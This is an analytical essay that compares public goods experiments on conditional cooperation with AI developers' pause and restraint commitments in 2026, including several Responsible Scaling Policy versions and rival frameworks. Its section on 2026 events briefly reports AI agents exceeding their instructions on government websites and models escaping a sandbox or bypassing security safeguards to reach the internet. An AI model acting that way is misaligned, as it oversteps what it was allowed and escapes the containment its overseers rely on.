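# Experimental evidence on conditional cooperation and its bearing on AI developer restraint

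## The public goods game and what it can say about AI developers

Conditional cooperation is the willingness to contribute to something that benefits a group as long as others contribute too. Economists have studied it for decades by giving people real money that they can keep or pay into a shared pool. Many participants pay in when they expect the others to, and stop when the others do not.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower development of the most capable AI models. His company, Anthropic, builds such models, and leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI, which compete with it, agreed within a day. Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, since no company wants to slow down first and find that its rivals took advantage.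 If AI developers say they will hold back provided their rivals do, what do experiments on conditional cooperation predict?

### The game and its payoffs

A social dilemma is a situation where each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. The prisoner's dilemma is the version with two parties and two choices. The public goods game extends it to a group whose members can choose how much to cooperate. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally among the players, however much each put in.

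Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used a standard version with four players and 20 tokens each. Every token in the pool grows to 1.6 tokens, so each of the four receives 0.4. This 0.4 is the marginal per capita return: what each player receives for every unit that anyone puts into the pool. A player's earnings are therefore

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

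If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth keeps 20 tokens and collects another 24 from the pool, for a total of 44. That player is a free rider, someone who contributes nothing and still shares in what others contribute. A lone contributor does worst, giving up 20 tokens and getting 8 back.

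| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

Contributing 20 tokens leaves a player 12 worse off, however many of the others contribute. The player earns 32 instead of 44 if all three others contribute, and 8 instead of 20 if none does. But each of the other three gains 8 tokens, so the group as a whole gains 12. An agreement among only some of the players can still benefit its members if enough of them join. Three contributors earn 24 each, more than the 20 they would have had if nobody contributed, though the outsider earns 44. Two contributors would earn only 16 each.

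Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give the general condition for a dilemma. With *n* players and a marginal per capita return of *a*, *a* must be less than 1 and *n* × *a* must be more than 1. If *a* were above 1, each player would profit from contributing, whatever the others did. If *n* × *a* were below 1, the group would be better off if nobody contributed.

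### One-shot and repeated play

Players who care only about their own earnings would contribute nothing, because keeping the tokens is the best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. But the 44 Zurich students in the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues contributed 6.7 tokens on average, a third of what they had. Half of them were conditional cooperators, who contribute more the more others contribute, even when it costs them money.

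Those students played once. In a one-shot game, a player will not play with the same partners again, so contributing cannot earn their goodwill for later. The researchers chose this design to rule out reputation as an explanation for generosity. A one-shot design can still have several rounds if the groups change after each one. Fehr and Gächter had 24 people at a time play ten rounds in "stranger" groups, which they reshuffled at random after every round, and the chance of meeting the same three people again in the next round was below 0.05 percent. In their "partner" groups, the same four people stayed together for all ten rounds, which makes it a repeated game.

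Selfish players should contribute nothing in the partner groups either, as long as everyone knows which round is the last. In round ten, a selfish player keeps everything because there are no later rounds to influence. A contribution in round nine therefore cannot secure cooperation in round ten, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. This argument, called backward induction, needs a stronger assumption than the one-shot argument does, because each player must be sure that the others are selfish too and will reason the same way. A selfish player who suspects that some partners are conditional cooperators may gain by contributing early so that those partners keep contributing. If nobody knows when the game will end, backward induction has no last round to start from. Even selfish players can then gain by cooperating, provided they care enough about future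 rounds and can respond to a defection by withdrawing their own cooperation.

### From tokens to AI development

A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, contributes the progress and revenue it gives up by slowing down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mostly to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. Amodei, the company's CEO, called the delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

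The public good is a lower risk of catastrophe, which benefits a developer whether or not it helped reduce that risk. The free rider is the company that continues at full speed while the others slow down. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the same comparison but treats the choice as binary, restrain or advance. The public goods game is a better fit because a company can also contribute a little, by slowing enough for safety research to keep up without stopping entirely.

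The condition for a dilemma carries over as well. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer one unit of profit and spares each developer *a* units of expected loss from a catastrophe. If *a* is above 1, the developer should delay for its own sake, whatever its rivals do. If *n* × *a* is below 1, the developers would lose by delaying together. The public might still want the delay, and the laboratory game is a poor guide to what is at stake in that case, because the four players in Zurich were the only people who could gain from the pool, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm do not run an AI company.

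### Where the translation strains

In the laboratory game, a player benefits from other people's contributions only through the shared pool. A developer benefits from a rival's pause both because the shared risk falls and because the rival falls behind.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the public goods problem from the effect of competition in a model of three labs that share a risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. Gan asks how much a further month of delay must cut the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule for all three labs, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A lab that decides alone, with no prize at stake, requires 0.75 points because it counts only its own third of the hazard. The public goods problem alone accounts for that gap. When arriving early also improves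 a lab's odds of winning the prize, the lab requires 8.3 points.

The last figure depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would put half their computing power into making models more capable, in a scenario where racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. By another measure, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and following a common rule, or 44 percent if the chance at full speed is 25 percent. Even the lower share is large, and standard public goods experiments include no such contest. When all the labs slow down together, their odds of winning stay the same, so the contest increases the temptation to defect without increasing what they gain by cooperating.

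*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies a race in which players have no common good to contribute to. In each round, paired participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised only the player's own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it when they were behind, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Both results come from exploratory analysis, done after the preregistered hypotheses were not supported. The experiment suggests that people also match each other's conduct in a race, but perhaps because they fear losing rather than because they are reluctant to be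 the only one contributing to a shared benefit.

The analogy also strains when a developer pauses alone. In the public goods game, a lone contributor loses money but still benefits the group, since 20 tokens from one player yield a quarter of what 80 tokens from four would. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one AI developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. On that view, the return on a lone pause is negative, and a company that refuses to pause alone is not free riding. The view also serves the interests of a company that would rather not pause. In Gan's model, by contrast, one lab's restraint lowers the risk, but by much less than a common rule would.

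Opinions differ about joint pauses too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop the technology first. He argues for slowing down instead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, before any international deal, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious.

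Laboratory players have no such disagreements. Fischbacher and colleagues had every participant answer ten control questions about the payoffs before the game began, and all of them answered correctly. So when a Zurich student kept the tokens, the researchers could rule out a mistaken belief about what the pool was worth. When a developer declines to slow down, an observer cannot easily tell selfishness from an honest belief that slowing would not help. Players may also value the good differently even when they fully understand it, and Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) cite a series of earlier experiments in which groups with such differences reached the best joint outcome less often.

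Finally, AI development may not be a social dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximizing firms that face a common disaster whenever the leader's capabilities run ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium (an outcome that neither firm can improve on by changing course alone), and self-interest is enough to sustain pacing. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar possibility for two states by allowing that winning could do a state more harm than good.

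In the middle range, a developer serves its own interest by keeping a promise to hold back only if its rival does, whereas a conditional cooperator in Zurich gave up money by matching others. If the AI race lies in that range, the experiments may understate how willing developers would be to hold back when their rivals do.

The labs in Gan's model, by contrast, keep racing when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Timing explains some of the disagreement. Each of Gan's labs picks one speed for the whole period, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and change speed at any moment. This is close to the difference between one-shot and repeated play.

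### What differs between the laboratory and the AI industry

Even where the payoffs match, the setting does not. Six differences decide how far the experimental findings carry over.

- The number of players. The standard game has four. Martin also counts four top US developers, but six companies, among them the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026. *The Tragedy of Productivity* counts states, universities and open-source communities as well.
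- The size of the stakes. The Zurich students went home with about $21 on average. Martin puts the expected stock market valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars each.
- What the players can see. After each round, Fehr and Gächter told participants exactly how much their group had contributed. AI companies can keep a new model secret for months, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such a lag makes pacing harder to sustain. Amodei proposes to place outside evaluators inside each company so that others can check whether it keeps its commitments.
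- Who decides. The students were in their first year, studied subjects other than economics and played for their own pocket money. Executives decide for a company, with investors, boards and staff to answer to, and governments may overrule them.
- Whether the players can talk to and punish one another. In the basic game they are anonymous and silent and have no way to penalize a free rider. The heads of AI companies make public statements all the time, but Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination among companies are "legally challenging" without government support. The White House accord sets no penalties.
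- Whether the game has an end. Laboratory players usually know the last round. Nobody has announced one for AI, yet the race may still have a finishing line, if the first company to reach some level of capability gains a lead that the others can never close, or if a catastrophe ends the game for all of them. A developer that believes the line is near has less reason to worry about how its rivals will respond afterwards.

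## What AI developers have promised about slowing down, and on what conditions

Players in a public goods game cooperate by giving up tokens, whereas AI developers have mostly issued promises and statements, which may require no sacrifice until someone has to act on them. Comparing their record with the experiments requires separating four kinds of conduct.

- An unconditional promise commits a company to hold back whatever its rivals do. It can still have other triggers, such as a new model reaching a dangerous level of ability.
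- A promise conditional on rivals makes a company's restraint depend on how its competitors behave or how close behind they are.
- A statement of support favors slowing down but commits the company to nothing.
- A costly act is a pause or delay that a company carries out at some expense to itself.

Only an act in which a developer gives something up corresponds directly to putting tokens in the pool. A promise that depends on what rivals do is closer to what a conditional cooperator might announce before the round begins.

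### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy's if-then rules, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model crossed a threshold of ability, such as being able to help create biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability. This was a pause commitment, a developer's statement that it will stop or delay training or releasing AI models under stated conditions.

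Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt policies like its own. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first. That is some evidence that developers match each other, but publishing a framework requires a developer to give up far less than pausing does.

Critics say that Anthropic presented its original promise as unconditional, and the company's own documents support them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. That description includes no exception for what competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is more explicit, describing the old commitment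 as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

Anthropic's policy was less absolute in its details than in its summary, which implied that the company would stop even if nobody else did. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its models would then add little to the overall risk.

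### Why Anthropic replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The safeguards that Anthropic believes would keep catastrophic risk low are now recommendations for the industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could take the lead.

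Anthropic's announcement gave further reasons, including that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the unclear evidence persuaded few of them. Governments had also moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.

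The remaining reason was that Anthropic doubted any single company could meet the higher levels of safeguards. It had introduced its third level on its own in May 2025, at a reasonable cost. For the higher levels, it cited a report from the research organization RAND, which judged a security standard meant to stop the world's most capable hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote that no rival had yet taken advantage of a pause by the company, but that this was likely enough to prepare for. In the experiments, a conditional cooperator who expects others to keep their tokens will hold back before they do, and so will a free rider who wants an excuse. Anthropic's text alone doesn't show which of the two the company resembles. If no single company could have put the higher safeguards in place, withdrawing the promise is little evidence of whether Anthropic is willing to cooperate.

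The episode does show that a company can easily take back a promise of this kind. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting a trust that oversees the company, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In the basic public goods game, by contrast, players cannot take back tokens they have contributed to the pool.

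### When Anthropic now commits to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors and cover three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
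| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

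Both commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. To meet this standard, either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, the effective scale of AI training would have to grow about 81-fold in a year when it would normally grow ninefold. The company clarified in the July version that steady progress would not meet the test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. The commitments may therefore start to apply only when AI development is already accelerating sharply.

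The commitment to match careful competitors comes closest to conditional cooperation as the Zurich experiment measured it. But conditional cooperators there gave more as others gave more, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay has a single threshold. If four other companies have highly capable models and three of them can show that the risk is contained, the fourth company's carelessness still releases Anthropic from the duty.

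Anthropic has committed to delay when it leads, whether or not other developers show restraint. The commitment applies only while rivals are too far behind to exploit the delay. Anthropic would give up less by using a lead for safety than by pausing in a close race.

That leaves out a situation that developers could easily face, in which several companies are a few months apart and at least one has weak safeguards. The appendix contains no commitment to delay in that case. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing anyway. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it added wording in April to make clear that it remained free to do so. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

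### Clauses at other developers

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. On paper, this promises somewhat more than matching, since a player who simply matched others would drop to the rival's level.

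The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a looser clause. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others would have to do so, or what evidence would count.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, committed the company to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. The promise does not mention rivals, but a reckless rival could weaken it, because Meta's model would no longer be unique once a competitor's model made the same catastrophe possible.

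All three companies gave themselves ways to do less if a rival did less. Anthropic's appendix also requires it to do more if rivals do more. If every leading competitor had strong safety measures, Anthropic would have to delay until it matched them. This second condition is more interesting to compare with experiments on conditional cooperation, because a selfish player in a one-shot game has no reason to give more when others do, whereas a player who stops contributing when others stop may be a conditional cooperator or may only want an excuse to stop.

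### The events of 2026

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted development of its models in July 2026 after the disclosure of a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published on August 18, appears to describe the same pause. It reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI had moved resources toward safety. On July 28, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

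By September, company leaders were discussing a joint slowdown. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Amodei called for slower development the next day, and Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made their own statements within nine hours. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

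Amodei later summarized his September plan as three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators; democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI; and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with them. It made no unilateral commitment on pace in September.

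Late that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the pause to a different incident, in which an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again.

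The White House accord followed on September 29. Amodei credits it with advocating steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. But the government behind the accord had little interest in enforcing a slowdown. Condon reports that President Trump had told journalists only days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed more specifically that developers commit not to cross common limits until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their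 perplexity per piece. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic look closer to any limit than it is. The players in Zurich did not have this problem because their contributions were all measured in the same unit.

Both companies published essays on November 30. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wrote that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable.

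In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their proposal as an agreement among AI companies that would require safeguards before each increase in capability.

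### Promises, support and costly acts

| Date | Event | Kind of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's original pause commitment | Unconditional promise, with exceptions in the details |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks | Promises conditional on rivals, in Meta's case only by implication |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's clause on rivals without comparable safeguards | Promise conditional on rivals |
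| February 2026 | Anthropic's new policy (appendix as of July) | Promise conditional on rivals |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's first pause | Costly act |
| July 28, 2026 | Employees' open letter | Statement of support |
| September 12, 2026 | Statements by Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis | Statements of support |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI's second pause | Costly act |
| September 29, 2026 | White House accord | Statement of support |
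| November 22, 2026 | Pachocki's proposal for common limits | Statement of support |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Costly act |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Unconditional promise |
| November 30, 2026 | OpenAI's call for shared limits and standards | Statement of support |

Some of these could be classified differently. The accord comes closest to a joint promise because the companies signed it, but signing did not bind any of them to slow down. The common limits Pachocki has proposed would become a promise conditional on what rivals do if developers adopted them. So far they are only a proposal, and OpenAI has not committed to following them alone.

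The 14-day wait counts as unconditional because Anthropic did not make it depend on anyone else, though by calling it experimental the company left itself room to drop it. Amodei made another promise, in a parenthesis, that is unconditional in the same sense. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on a belief held inside the company, which outsiders cannot observe.

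How much the companies sacrificed is harder to establish. Lotz reports that both have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. But a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader wrote that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice whatever the training schedule was. Whether the pause itself was a sacrifice depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done in those weeks, which only Anthropic knows. In laboratory experiments, the experimenter sets the cost of each contribution and therefore knows it.

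OpenAI's pauses may have served its own interests. After its own agents have misbehaved, a company has selfish reasons to stop and repair its safeguards, since another incident could bring lawsuits or regulation and drive away customers. In the notation of the public goods game, *a* may then be above 1, in which case pausing is not a sacrifice. Siddiqui adds that OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company may lose less by pausing training when customers are waiting to use the same chips. According to Amodei, no such incident prompted Anthropic's delay. That makes the delay a better candidate for a voluntary contribution, although protecting a model from theft also serves the company that owns it.

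Neither company cited a rival's restraint as its reason for slowing down. The order of events could reflect reciprocity, since Anthropic's delay began about two months after all four leaders had spoken in favor of pacing and OpenAI had paused for a second time. It could equally well reflect each company responding to its own problems, or both responding to the same pressure from lawmakers and experts. We would need to know what Anthropic would have done if OpenAI had kept training to tell these explanations apart.

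## Conditional cooperation: what it is and how it is measured

Someone who contributes alongside generous partners might or might not have done so alongside stingy ones. Similarly, we can't observe what Anthropic would have done in 2026 if OpenAI had kept training. In experiments, researchers address this problem by asking each player in advance for a decision in every possible case, then paying the players according to those decisions.

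### What counts as conditional cooperation

In this literature, conditional cooperation is a preference. Researchers look for it in one-shot games because other motives can produce the same behavior in repeated games.

One of these is the selfish use of tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying what the partner did in the previous round. A player who cares only about money can have good reason to follow this strategy while the game continues. In a round known to be the last, or with a stranger, that player keeps all the money, while a conditional cooperator still matches what the partner gives, at a cost.

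An unconditional altruist also gives at a cost, but regardless of what others give. In the standard public goods game, a token in the pool is worth the same to the other players however much they contributed. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, note that simple theories of altruism therefore predict that a person contributes the same amount whatever the others do.

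A conformist follows what others do regardless of how it affects anyone's earnings, perhaps out of respect for a norm or because they assume the others know something. A conformist and a person who cares about fairness could give identical answers in a one-shot game, so telling them apart takes further experiments.

A company's leaders might put a conditional clause in its policy because they are willing to make a sacrifice if others do, because they expect to gain from matching others, or because they want an excuse to do less.

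### The strategy method, step by step

Fischbacher and colleagues adapted the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Players state in advance what they would do for each possible choice by others, and the experimenter pays them according to those answers. The Zurich students played the four-person, 20-token game this way, without knowing what anyone else had decided.

1. Each student chose an unconditional contribution, a single number from 0 to 20.
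2. Each student filled in a contribution table. It listed the 21 possible average contributions of the other three players, rounded to whole tokens, and the student wrote down a contribution for each.
3. A participant threw a four-sided die to select one member of each group. For that member the table counted, and for the other three the unconditional contributions counted.
4. The experimenters averaged those three contributions, found that average in the selected member's table, and added the amount written there to the pool.

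Suppose three players make unconditional contributions of 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. The selected player's table has a 5 in the row for an average of 6. The pool then receives 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each player, so the selected player earns 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2. With a 0 in that row, the player would have earned 27.2, and so gave up 3 tokens to come close to matching the others.

Any of the 21 rows could end up counting, so students had a reason to take each one seriously. A selfish student should have written 0 in every row.

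### How many people are conditional cooperators

Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators. Thirteen were free riders, who entered zero in every row. Six had hump-shaped tables, in which their contributions rose roughly in line with the others' up to about 10 tokens and then fell. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than they received. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly in every row, and fewer than 12 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues called this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias".

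Kocher, Cherry and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional cooperation on three continents*, ran the same kind of experiment with 36 students in each of North Carolina, Innsbruck and Tokyo. They used groups of three and a marginal per capita return of 0.6. To keep the sessions comparable, they followed one written script and had the translated instructions put back into English. Conditional cooperators were the most common type at all three sites, but they were nearly twice as common in the American sample as in the other two, and the American ones matched others' contributions more closely.

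*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and classified everyone by the same rules. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and very few people gave a fixed amount above zero. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) reports the shares from that analysis.

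| Sample | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, 44 students | 50% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| North Carolina, 36 students | 81% | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Innsbruck, 36 students | 44% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| Tokyo, 36 students | 42% | 36% | 11% | 11% |
| 17 pooled replications | 61% | 19% | 10% | 9% |

Each country was represented by one university, so the American result may reflect that university's students as much as Americans in general. The pooled figure of 61 percent is a better guide, but it includes many people who would contribute much less than the others' average. Thöni and Volk count a table as conditionally cooperative if its entries never fall as the others' average rises, and rise at least once. Someone who writes 0 in 20 rows and 1 in the last would qualify.

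### Are conditional cooperators confused?

The 13 free riders in Zurich entered only zeros in their tables, yet their unconditional contributions averaged 2 tokens. The hope of drawing more from a conditional cooperator does not explain this well. A player who adds three tokens loses 1.8 after the return from the pool, and even a perfect matcher responds by adding only one token, which returns 0.4 to the first player. Some of these students may have misunderstood the game.

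Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, suspected that misunderstanding might also explain the conditional cooperators. They had people play a public-goods game with computers and told them that the other players were computers.

- A person who contributes out of concern for others has no reason to contribute when the other players are computers, since nobody else receives the money.
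- People contribute in games with computers anyway, and they divide into the same types as they do with humans.
- Something other than concern for people must therefore produce the pattern with computers, and the likeliest candidate is a mistaken idea of how to earn the most.
- If a mistake can produce the whole pattern with computers, it can also do so with humans, and there is no need to assume a social preference.

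ZME Science, citing the paper, reports that 36 of the 72 participants (50 percent) were conditional cooperators when playing with computers and 15 (21 percent) were free riders. These shares are close to those in games with humans. People who misunderstood the game also cooperated more, and correct answers to standard control questions did not guarantee understanding. The Zurich students' perfect scores on such questions are therefore weaker evidence that they understood the game.

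Many participants seem to think, mistakenly, that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute, as it would if the group had to reach some minimum total. A selfish person who believed this would fill in the table with larger contributions when the others contribute more.

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 845 people in Lausanne. Each filled in one table for human partners and another for computers that would contribute at random. With humans, 76 percent cooperated conditionally, compared with 69 percent with computers, and participants contributed 89 percent as much with computers as with humans. For some participants, the boxes for the computer game already contained zeros, yet 70 percent of them changed the entries and gave money. Only 7 percent of all participants cooperated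 conditionally with humans and gave nothing in the game with computers.

That last figure comes from a strict test. It includes only people free of both confusion and habit, so it leaves out anyone who cares about fairness but also puts a token or two into the computers' pool. Among those who contributed with humans, about a quarter gave identical answers in both tables. Most therefore changed their answers in some way, but the overall difference was small.

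Katuščák and Miklánek avoided computer players. In their experiment with 191 students in Prague, every group had four people who all earned money from the pool, and the researchers varied where the other members' contributions came from. For each version, they measured how much a participant's own contribution rose, on average, for each additional token shown at the top of a column in the table.

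| Source of the other members' contributions | Number that participants responded to | Rise in own contribution per token |
|---|---|---|
| Their own choices | Their average contribution | 0.50 |
| Choices made by three people outside the group | Their average contribution | 0.49 |
| Random draws by computer | Their average contribution | 0.44 |
| Random draws by computer | Average of three unrelated random numbers | 0.32 |

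Each step down the table removes a possible motive. When the contributions come from outsiders' choices, participants cannot be returning their own partners' kindness, and the response hardly changes. When a computer sets the contributions, there is no human example to conform to. In the last version, the number is unrelated to what anyone gave or earned, so a dislike of unequal earnings cannot matter either. Almost two-thirds of the response remains. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute it mainly to confusion and to anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision. They attribute about a quarter of the original response to dislike of inequality, a tenth to conformity and almost none to reciprocity.

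In a follow-up with clearer instructions, where each participant saw only one version of the table, the unexplained share was 59 percent. It was 45 percent among participants who answered every quiz question correctly, though this group was selected for being good at the quiz. The calculation also assumes that the motives simply add together. Even so, it is strong evidence both that confusion inflates the usual measure and that it does not account for all of it.

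In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tried to remove the confusion by telling about half of their 93 participants that contributing nothing would maximize their own income, and explaining why. Of those participants, 67 percent were conditional cooperators, compared with 60 percent of those who received standard instructions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to reliably detect a fall of less than about 40 percent in unconditional contributions. The explanation also did not significantly improve participants' answers to the control questions, which leaves some doubt about how much confusion it removed.

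In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required participants to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. By their measure, at most 4 percent still misunderstood the game. They concluded that social preferences are crucial when people play with other humans, and that social norms may be the main reason they contribute when playing with computers.

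Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74 percent of the participants in the second of Wang's two experiments had failed a different question, the one used in the 2016 study. It asked whether the contribution that maximizes a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute. Wang's question asked for the most profitable contribution when the others had put in 30. The correct answer is zero, but a person could give it and still believe the answer would change if the others had put in 50.

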